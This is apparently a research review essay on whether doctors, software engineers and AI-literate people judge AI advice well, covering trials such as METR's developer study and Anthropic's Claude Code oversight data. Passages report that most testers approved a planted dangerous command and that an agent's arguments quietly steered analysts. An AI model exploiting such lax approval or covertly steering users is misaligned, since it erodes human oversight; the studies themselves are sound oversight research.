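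For some physicians the result came from a dipstick, a common urine test that gives an immediate reading. For others it came from a hypothetical AI tool that used patients' records to predict the outcome of a laboratory test. The researchers told both groups that their method detected 80 percent of infections and correctly cleared 60 percent of patients without one, so under Bayes' rule, both groups should have responded the same way. A positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative one divides them by three. A physician who first puts the chance of infection at 50 percent should therefore raise it to 67 percent after a positive result or lower it to 25 percent after a negative one.

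Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result but only about 11 after an AI result. Of those with the AI tool, 34.1 percent largely ignored it, changing their estimates by less than three points for most patients. Only 6.7 percent of those with the dipstick largely ignored it.

The physicians who did use the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as others responded to a positive dipstick. But they responded too weakly to its negative results, which were more informative. Danish doctors learn that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out an infection, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the physicians had no such rule of thumb for the AI, even though they had the figures to work one out. This also affected treatment, as physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their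 minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

### Endoscopists who changed right diagnoses

In a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the digestive tract with a camera, experts seem to have rejected correct advice more often than non-experts. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed how four experts and 18 non-experts judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The endoscopists judged the videos with and without AI. Experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one despite correct AI advice. The researchers attribute this to aversion to algorithms.

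This finding rests on only 11 decisions, five by experts and six by non-experts. The difference is significant only when these decisions are counted as a share of the diagnoses that changed when the AI was right, which was 5 of 21 for experts and 6 of 76 for non-experts. In all 11 cases, the endoscopist abandoned a diagnosis that they had made without the AI and that the AI then supported, so aversion to algorithms is an odd explanation. The endoscopists may have judged the video differently on a second viewing.

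The cases in which the endoscopist and the AI disagreed are more informative, and the published counts make it possible to compare them.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without AI, AI right: changed to the right diagnosis | 16 of 57 (28%) | 70 of 183 (38%) |
| Right without AI, AI wrong: kept the right diagnosis | 13 of 18 (72%) | 37 of 52 (71%) |
| Right without AI, AI right: changed to a wrong diagnosis | 5 of 183 (3%) | 6 of 457 (1%) |

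The experts accepted fewer of the AI's corrections and were no better at resisting its errors. We would expect this if they were more stubborn but no more discerning. But the ten-point difference in accepted corrections could easily be due to chance, especially with only four experts.

Both groups rejected most of the corrections they needed. In interviews, endoscopists often could give no specific reason for disregarding the AI except that it "did not feel right".

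### Is discounting a bias or reasonable caution?

An expert who does not know how reliable a system is has good reason to discount it. The Danish physicians had years of experience with dipsticks, but only the researchers' word for the AI tool's accuracy. Suppose a physician thought there was an even chance that the tool was useless, giving a positive result for 60 percent of patients whether or not they had an infection. If this physician first put the chance of infection at 50 percent, they should raise it to 58 percent after a positive result and lower it to 38 percent after a negative one. That is about half the change that Bayes' rule requires if the stated accuracy is certain. Moderate doubt could therefore account for the average discount of 41 percent, though the third of physicians who largely ignored the tool must have doubted it much more.

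Huang and colleagues found that physicians who mentioned scepticism about the tool or its lack of transparency were more likely to ignore it. Those who ignored it also tended to work in clinics that used less technology, but their prescribing was no worse by the study's measures. They may have been competent doctors with little experience of such tools.

Doctors can also reject advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Medical Economics (2025) reports a Johns Hopkins University study in which physicians rated colleagues who appeared to rely on generative AI as less competent. None of the Danish physicians mentioned legal liability, but malpractice suits are very rare in Denmark, so doctors elsewhere may worry about it more.

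Caution about an unknown system explains the radiologists' behavior less well. Agarwal and colleagues gave them figures on the AI's performance and showed them 50 examples of its output, and only 16 percent of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate. Rewards for accuracy did not significantly change the results. The researchers leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked.

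People can also discount advice because they think too highly of their own judgement. In another experiment by Logg et al., 88 percent of participants chose to be paid for the accuracy of an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66 percent chose the algorithm's estimate over their own. They were equally confident in the algorithm in both cases. The online fact-checkers studied by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky responded to the AI's assessments about as much as they should have, but still made too little use of them, almost entirely because they overrated their own information.

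*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found widespread overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials. Overconfidence could explain why the professionals in Logg's research discounted both human and algorithmic advice. Agarwal and colleagues mention an analysis by Martin in which radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more from AI.

People may reject sound advice simply because they think of themselves as experts. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues gave 455 people financial decisions and AI advice that was always sound. The 115 who rated their own financial skills highest switched to the AI's recommendation 38.2 percent of the time, compared with 73.4 percent for the others. Rejecting the advice was often harmless, because each decision had two good options and the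 AI recommended the other one to anyone who had already chosen one of them. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for whether people had started with a good option.

When the AI sometimes withheld its advice, the self-rated experts accepted more of the advice they received (53.3 percent) and the other participants accepted slightly less (68.1 percent). Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people tire of comparing every recommendation with their own view. Alternatively, the advice may have seemed more valuable because participants had read that the AI would give it only when it was likely to help.

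Caution does not easily explain why experts count the same evidence twice. In a second part of the Danish experiment, physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. Some read that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, and others read that the two results were independent. The first group should have changed their estimates by 7.3 points less, but the two groups responded almost identically. Physicians who ignored the AI and relied only on the dipstick would have responded the same way in both groups, which could explain part of this result. If a third of physicians did this, though, the groups should still have differed by about five points, and the data rule out a difference larger than three.

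## How well do software engineers judge the AI tools they use?

Software engineers have been poor judges of how much time AI tools save them, even on projects they knew well. It is less clear whether they are better at judging the code these tools write, because few experiments have planted errors in that code and counted how many the engineers caught.

Software engineers who use an AI tool every day have domain expertise, practice with the tool, responsibility for the result, and often some AI literacy. If this combination produces calibrated trust, we would expect these engineers to show it.

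### What developers believed and what METR measured

In early 2025, the non-profit research institute METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years and made about 1,500 contributions each (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

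The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI models built in. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

| | Effect of AI on time | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
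|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The trial used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the measured slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, but it is still useful evidence about self-assessment. The margin of error for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 percent. Even if the true slowdown was only 2 percent, the developers, who believed the tool had saved them 20 percent, were off by 22 percentage points. The trial therefore provides stronger evidence that the developers misjudged the tool than that it slowed them down much.

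The developers were fairly good at predicting how long a task would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at r = 0.64 for tasks with AI and r = 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is hard to observe because a developer who fixes a bug with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it.

The measured times came from the developers' own records, so they had the figures that contradicted their belief. But each developer did only about 15 tasks of varying difficulty, so the pattern would have been hard to see without careful comparison. Their estimate was 43 percentage points from the measured result before they used the tool and only four points closer afterward.

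The developers could work without AI on any task, but in the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, they used it on about 84 percent of the tasks where it was allowed. This would be over-reliance if they cared only about time, but some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be worth a few extra minutes. The lower effort may also explain the mistaken belief, if people judge how long they have worked partly by how hard it felt.

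### Was the problem a lack of practice?

The software developer Simon Willison suggested that AI tools take much longer to learn than people expect, and that the developers in the trial were still learning. More than half had never used Cursor before. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did get faster.

Nate Rush, one of the trial's researchers, replied that inexperience with the tools could not explain why this result differed, because earlier studies had found speedups among developers with similar or less experience. Over 90 percent of the trial's developers had used language models before. Rush added that heavy users of AI may become worse at working without it, which would make AI appear more helpful in a comparison like this one.

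Developers in the trial showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. This is evidence against a short learning curve, but it doesn't rule out skills that take hundreds of hours to learn. In any case, a lack of practice could more easily explain why the developers were slow than why they thought they were fast.

Domain expertise may have contributed to the slowdown. The developers lost more time on tasks they knew well, and they said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project. Someone who already knows how to fix a bug gains less from a suggestion but still has to read it. The developers' expertise did not make them notice the slowdown, though it may have made their forecasts less optimistic than those of the outside experts.

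### The 2026 follow-up

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of −18 percent for the returning developers and −4 percent for the new ones. These figures are changes in completion time, so negative values mean faster work. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would take the returning developers about 82 minutes with it and the new developers about 96.

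The returning developers' result changed from 19 percent slower in the first trial to 18 percent faster, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes it as essentially unchanged. The new results are uncertain for both groups, with a margin of error from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower for the returning developers and from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower for the new ones.

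METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made the problem worse. Some developers also ran several AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

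METR concludes that AI probably saved more time than the experiment measured, but this assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up most. If they can't, AI would have sped up the tasks they held back as much as the ones they submitted, and leaving those tasks out would not bias the result much.

METR's published data allow a partial test of this assumption, because the developers again forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. By one estimate, AI cut the time by 12 percent on tasks where developers expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5 percent on the others. This suggests that developers could predict, to some extent, where AI would help more. But the analysis used a one-hour cutoff partly because higher cutoffs gave larger differences, and it gave no margins of error. The cutoff also favours long tasks, since AI cannot save an hour on a 40-minute task.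 The difference may simply reflect AI helping more with longer tasks, which developers were already good at identifying.

### Later estimates of speed

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset.

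Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value by two or more measures. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates, but they may instead have corrected too far or done work that AI helped with less.

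METR recommends that future surveys ask managers or people who study productivity instead of the workers who use the tools. This makes sense if the problem is that users can't see how they would have done without AI, though managers can't see that directly either.

More recent evidence leaves little doubt that AI speeds up at least some technical work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a program for training AI models run faster. Those randomly assigned the newer Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others did in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Giving everyone the same task prevents developers from holding tasks back. But because everyone used AI, the pilot measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, not how much time AI saves overall.

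*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a METR assessment of the AI company Anthropic. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Developers who now say that AI makes them faster may well be right, but the 2025 trial suggests that they would say so even if it did not.

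### Do developers notice when the code is wrong?

A developer can be wrong about how much time a tool saves and still be a good judge of its code. In the 2025 trial, developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Their submitted work seemed similar in quality with and without AI. The developers were evidently selective, but the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial can't show what share of the AI's mistakes the developers caught.

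An earlier experiment also found that people using AI did worse than they thought. Perry, Srivastava, Kumar and Boneh (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, programming tasks in which security mattered. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their instructions to it wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities. The assistant used an early OpenAI model, so the result is weak evidence of how secure AI-written code is now.

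Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people notice that an agent is about to do something dangerous. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

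The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This looks like the complacency that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in people monitoring a reliable system. But part of the drop may have occurred because testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so we can't tell whether they became worse at recognising danger or just approved everything more readily.

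The testers probably had less reason to be careful than engineers do at work, because they used an environment built for the study, where a destructive command would not have destroyed anything of theirs. Anthropic did not compare senior and junior programmers. It also published the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Even so, the great majority of testers approved a clearly dangerous command that a reviewer needs very little expertise to question.

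Anthropic reports that ordinary users approve 97 percent of permission requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent if one command in a hundred were dangerous. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But people can reject a plan because they want something different, which is easier than noticing an error in it.

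### Following an agent when there is no right answer

Programmers also have to make choices that no test can settle, such as how to structure a program or which statistical method to use. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied such choices with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to estimate what causes what. Each practitioner analysed data with an AI coding agent and recommended whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory service.

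The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible options each. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Participants did not know about the coin flips. They chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. If the agent had not influenced them, their choices would have matched it about half the time.

Participants who had already taken a side were also 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

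Research experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment. With only 50 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience. Even if experience helped somewhat, the group still followed the agent most of the time.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not an error, and this was not automation bias in the usual sense. Following it may even have been sensible. IT之家 reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in the method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. A practitioner who knows the agent is better at avoiding such flaws has some reason to trust its recommendations on other matters too. But when many people use the same agent, their analyses may agree only because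 it tends to recommend the same option. A reader who took this agreement as independent confirmation would make the same mistake as the radiologists who counted overlapping evidence twice.

### Do experienced users supervise agents better?

As people gain practice with Claude Code, they more often let it run without approving each action. In the usage records analyzed in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did it in over 40 percent.

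Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

The increase in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users monitor the agent, because people who had stopped watching entirely could not interrupt at the right moment. But it doesn't necessarily mean that they catch more errors. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input. New users can also stop an action by refusing permission, while people who have switched off permission requests can only interrupt. And if the agent does more per turn when it doesn't have to ask, users could interrupt more turns while stopping a smaller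 share of its actions.

Users also interrupt agents for mixed reasons. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions and found that in 32 percent, users were supplying missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped the agent because they had enough help to continue on their own.

Less frequent checking may be justified if the agent has become more reliable. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But comparing new and experienced users does not reliably show whether practice improves calibration, because people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving a group that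 trusted it from the start.

The testers' results suggest that people pay less attention to permission requests as they get used to them, while the interruptions suggest that at least some experienced users still pay attention in other ways. The same person might click through 50 requests without reading them and then notice that the agent is editing the wrong file. Researchers could test whether practice improves supervision by planting the same harmful actions in the agent's work for new and experienced users and counting how many each group stops in time.

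Programming experience is different from experience with an AI agent. In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, 46 percent distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33 percent trusted it. Experienced developers were the most cautious, with 20 percent highly distrusting the tools and 2.6 percent highly trusting them. But Anthropic cites research by Sarkar (2025) that found experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. The two findings come from different groups, but they are compatible. A senior developer may distrust AI tools in general but give them clearer instructions than a junior developer does, and so get code worth accepting more often.

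### When engineers mainly review

As agents write more of the code, engineers spend more of their time deciding whether to accept it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million records of work at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. AI agents made coding more productive, but reviews took longer, involved more comments and led to revisions more often. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* likewise reports that developers using AI write much more code but don't release as much new software.

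These results suggest that reviewers have not simply approved the extra code without checking it, but they don't show that reviewers catch enough of its faults. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which bugs per developer and incidents per accepted change grew several times faster than individual productivity. Reviewers may have become less careful, but the same could happen if their skill stayed constant. For example, a team that catches 80 percent of faults misses two when the code contains 10, and four when it contains 20.

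Engineers may also be unable to read everything their AI tools write. Fortin (2026) reports in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* that an internal Anthropic study found employees' agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need more than half their working week to read everything the agents wrote. Calibrated trust then depends increasingly on choosing what to check.

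Reviewing also removes a source of independent evidence, because the engineer sees the agent's solution before working one out. The same thing happened in the experiments where people judged a case after seeing the AI's suggestion. Software has an advantage over medicine because engineers can run a program and test what it does. But if the agent also writes the tests, it may repeat in them any misunderstanding of what the program should do. For example, an agent that misreads a tax rule could write a wrong calculation and a test that confirms it.

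To catch that error, a reviewer would need to know the tax rule more than the programming language. In another study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people who knew the subject of a task well succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings, but coding proficiency did not bring the same benefit. These users chose their own tasks, so experts may have picked ones that suited the agent. Still, the finding fits the evidence from medicine that independent knowledge of the case helps people catch a system's mistakes.

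## Does understanding AI make people judge it better?

People who know more about AI don't reliably judge its output better. In an experiment in nine countries, reliance on an AI aid first rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, but this doesn't show whose judgement was better. In two smaller studies, people who gave themselves high ratings for technical understanding of AI overestimated how well they had done with AI's help slightly more than others did.

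Most professionals who understand AI also know the subject they use it for, so it is hard to tell which kind of knowledge helps them judge it. To study AI literacy on its own, researchers can choose a task that requires little subject knowledge, such as recognising aircraft from a short list of features.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave such a task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide and could not see the whole aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.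 The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

The index of AI background combined three measures and ran from 0 to 1. Familiarity, which counted for two fifths, was whether people had heard or read about AI. Experience, also two fifths, was whether they had programmed and whether they recognised AI in applications they used. Knowledge, the remaining fifth, came from two quiz questions, so a person could score 0.8 without answering either correctly. The questions were so hard that only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both right.

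The table shows how often people changed their answer after an AI recommendation, as predicted by a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between them.

| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Overall index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

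Horowitz and Kahn expected this pattern. They argue that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, while people who know a little think they understand it but have not learned its limits. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. People who know a lot about AI should recognise when it helps and when to check it.

The fall in switching at the upper end is less certain than the table suggests. About three quarters of participants scored below 0.31 on the overall index, and the highest reported score was 0.86. The published equation gives a switching rate of 16 percent only at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86 it gives about 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no AI background. In the equation, switching peaks at a score of about 0.42, so for most participants more AI background went with more switching.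 In the unadjusted averages, it peaks at about 0.2.

A larger problem is that the curve combines switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones. Participants got only 53 percent of practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50. If their first answers were equally accurate in the main rounds and the aid was right half the time, someone with perfect judgement would switch in about 24 percent of rounds, always from a wrong answer to a right one. This is close to the peak that Horowitz and Kahn interpret as over-reliance, and someone who switched at random could have the same rate.

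An additional analysis comes closer to measuring judgement. Among people who got fewer than three of the five practice rounds right, the share of switches that corrected an error rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. This suggests that AI background may help people who are poor at the task, though few participants were at the upper end of the AI background scale.

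The experiment could not test the most obvious benefit of AI literacy, which is knowing where a system is likely to fail. The researchers randomised the errors, so participants could detect them only by looking at the aircraft.

### Military cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly revised index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the other group.

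In the easier rounds, people could check the AI's recommendation against the visible features. After the researchers adjusted for AI background, practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, cadets followed wrong advice in 8.3 percent of cases in these rounds and the public in 18.2 percent. The cadets probably also began with more correct answers that wrong advice could lead them to change, since they got 77 percent of practice rounds right and the public 52 percent.

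AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, so the cadets' advantage probably came from something else, such as military training or taking the task more seriously. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and only the public sample included people from other countries.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were no better than the public at accepting right advice, because both groups rejected it in about 45 percent of trials. But this figure seems to include trials in which people had no reason to change their first answer because it was already right. It covers 1,592 trials by the public, about as many as all the easy rounds with an AI recommendation (702 people × 5 rounds × 45 percent ≈ 1,580), and in many of those rounds the recommendation must have agreed with the first answer. If the cadets made fewer errors in their first answers,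 they could have accepted a larger share of the corrections they needed, even with equal rejection rates.

The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well the developers had tested an aid. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when they read that the aid had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still under way. The public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Responding to such information is part of calibrated trust, but it could not improve accuracy here because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

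### AI students and unexplained numbers

Technical training also affects how people interpret a system's explanations. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021), a study of explainable AI, compared 96 US students taking a university AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no AI background. The groups were similar in age and education.

Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched three robots perform the same actions, which sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. One robot gave reasons in ordinary language, such as needing to wait for a gap between boulders. Another only announced its actions, for example that it would stand still. The third displayed five numbers without labels.

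The numbers were Q-values, a program's estimates of how much future reward each available action will bring. The program chooses the action with the highest value, so Q-values show which action it will choose but not why that action has the highest value.

Participants ranked the robots on intelligence, understandability and three other qualities. Both groups tended to prefer the robot that gave reasons. The AI students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its actions, but ranked it more intelligent. One wrote that mathematics had "an aura of intelligence." Many students thought they could use the numbers to find faults in the robot, even though they did not know what the numbers meant.

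People without AI training were also impressed by the numbers, but for a different reason. Some took their own inability to understand the numbers as a sign of the robot's higher intelligence. Across all five qualities, the AI students had 2.15 times the odds of ranking the robot with the numbers higher. The groups did not differ statistically significantly on intelligence alone, so the study does not firmly show that training made the robot with the numbers seem more intelligent.

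Ehsan and colleagues call this faith in numbers unwarranted, which is right for the students who could not interpret them. But the numbers did determine the robots' actions, and a small minority of students worked out that each number stood for an action. The ordinary-language reasons came from a separate program trained to produce plausible explanations, so they may not have matched how the robot chose its actions. People who prefer those reasons could therefore also trust a system too much.

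The ranking format may have exaggerated the effect. Participants could not rank robots as equal, although all three had performed identically. Someone who thought the numbers were almost no evidence of intelligence still had to rank that robot above or below each of the others. Participants also never had to decide whether to follow or overrule a robot, so the study measured their impressions of the robots, not their reliance on them.

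### Wanting to use AI and knowing when to trust it

People who know less about AI are often more eager to use it, as Tully, Longoni and Appel found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025). In a survey of 301 people recruited online, 64 percent expected the opposite, and only 17 percent predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it less. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurer which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

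The researchers ran seven studies, one of which compared 27 countries. In most of the others, they tested people's knowledge of AI with a quiz of 17 or 25 questions. Undergraduates who scored lower were more willing to use AI for their assignments. In another study, people who scored lower reported using AI more often over the previous six months.

Tully and colleagues suggest that people who don't understand how AI works are more likely to find it magical. For example, predicting how funny a joke is seems to require a sense of humour, so a program that does this may amaze people who don't know that it works by detecting patterns in data. They tested this explanation by varying the task. For tasks that did not seem to require human qualities, the result reversed, and people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

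People who knew more about AI generally considered it more capable and more ethical, and feared it less. The less knowledgeable people were therefore keener for some reason other than thinking AI worked better. Biswas and colleagues also found high expectations among people with more AI literacy.

Willingness to use AI does not show whether a person can tell when it is wrong. A student who lets AI write every essay may check its output more carefully than one who rarely uses it. The studies also do not show which group made better decisions about when to use AI. Avoiding AI for tasks that seem to require human qualities is sensible only if AI does those tasks badly, and a task that seems to need a sense of humour may not be hard for a computer.

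Surveys comparing the opinions of AI experts and the public don't show which group judges AI output better. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that US experts were much more optimistic about AI than the public was. The experts may have good reasons for their optimism, but an opinion about AI's effect on society does not help anyone decide whether a particular diagnosis or line of code is right.

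General attitudes toward AI can be a poor predictor of how people respond to its advice. The cadets' average score on a scale of trust in AI was 0.61, almost the same as the public's 0.59, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The two groups' answers to individual questions differed more than their average scores did. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. The cadets were more worried that AI is dangerous, but also more convinced that it has many beneficial uses.

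### Overestimating one's work with AI

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people know how well they perform with AI. In each of two studies, about 245 people answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). They had to send it at least one message per question. Afterwards they estimated how many they had answered correctly. The second study also had 207 people work without AI, and it offered both groups a bonus for accurate estimates.

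| Group | Correct answers out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT helped people answer more questions correctly, but they still overestimated their scores. People without AI overestimated theirs by about the same amount, so the second study provides no evidence that AI caused the overestimation.

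The researchers measured AI literacy by asking the people who used ChatGPT to rate their own technical understanding, critical judgement and practical skills. Those who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more (r = 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second). This small effect accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in overestimation. In the first study, a person one standard deviation above average in technical understanding overestimated their score by about 0.8 questions more than an average person.

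Technical understanding did not help people answer more questions correctly either (r = −0.06 and −0.04). ChatGPT's errors in these studies were real and not assigned at random, so knowing how language models fail could in principle have helped. But people who thought they understood the technology well may not have had this knowledge.

After each answer, participants also rated their confidence in it. If we picked one right and one wrong answer by the same person at random, the right answer would have the higher confidence rating about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for someone who could not tell them apart. In the second study, people who rated their technical understanding higher were worse at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones (r = −0.21). The correlation in the first study was also negative but not statistically significant. This is the most direct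 evidence against the idea that AI literacy improves judgement from case to case, but it depends on people's ratings of their own technical understanding.

People who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their answers to logic questions. Tully and colleagues wrote their quizzes partly because existing measures tend to capture what people believe they know. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They did not ask the group without AI about AI literacy, so they cannot show whether technically confident people overestimate themselves only when they use AI. Confidence with technology did not protect the Greek teachers from harsh AI grades, nor did technical skill stop the developers in METR's trial from misjudging their speed.

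Participants also overestimated ChatGPT. In the first study, they thought it would solve about 17 of the 20 questions on its own, but it solved an average of 13.65. Most participants described relying heavily on its answers, so their estimates of their own scores depended partly on how accurate they thought ChatGPT was. With a newer model that solved 19 of the 20 questions, the same people might have underestimated their scores. General knowledge of AI can make these estimates less accurate if it comes from experience with a system much better or worse than the current one.

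### Do the people who build a system oversee it better than those who operate it?

None of the researchers mentioned so far gave a system's builders and its operators the same outputs and counted how many errors each group caught. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) suggests showing engineers and ordinary riders of self-driving cars the same explanations, but to compare their perceptions and preferences. Ehsan and colleagues chose AI students as likely future builders, but those students had not built the robots they judged.

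Builders may have a better idea of which errors to expect. Ehsan and colleagues describe a 2018 field study by Passi and Jackson in which business analysts saw a system's accuracy score as a measure of whether it was good or bad, while data scientists thought about the kinds of error behind the score, such as false alarms and missed cases. This matters for oversight because a program that reads 95 of 100 scans correctly might have missed a tumour in each of the other five. Builders may also know which kinds of patient were rare in the training data.

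Operators often know more than designers about the conditions in which a system works. A nurse may know that a sensor on the ward tends to slip, while the engineer who designed the program assumes its readings are accurate. Operators are also more likely to have the domain expertise to recognise a wrong output.

Even a direct comparison could be misleading if builders had better tools, because they might catch more errors by seeing more of what the system was doing. According to Ehsan and colleagues, most explanation tools in use serve AI engineers rather than the people who use the finished systems. A fair test would give both groups the same information and include errors that builders could predict from the system's design and errors that operators could recognise from their work.

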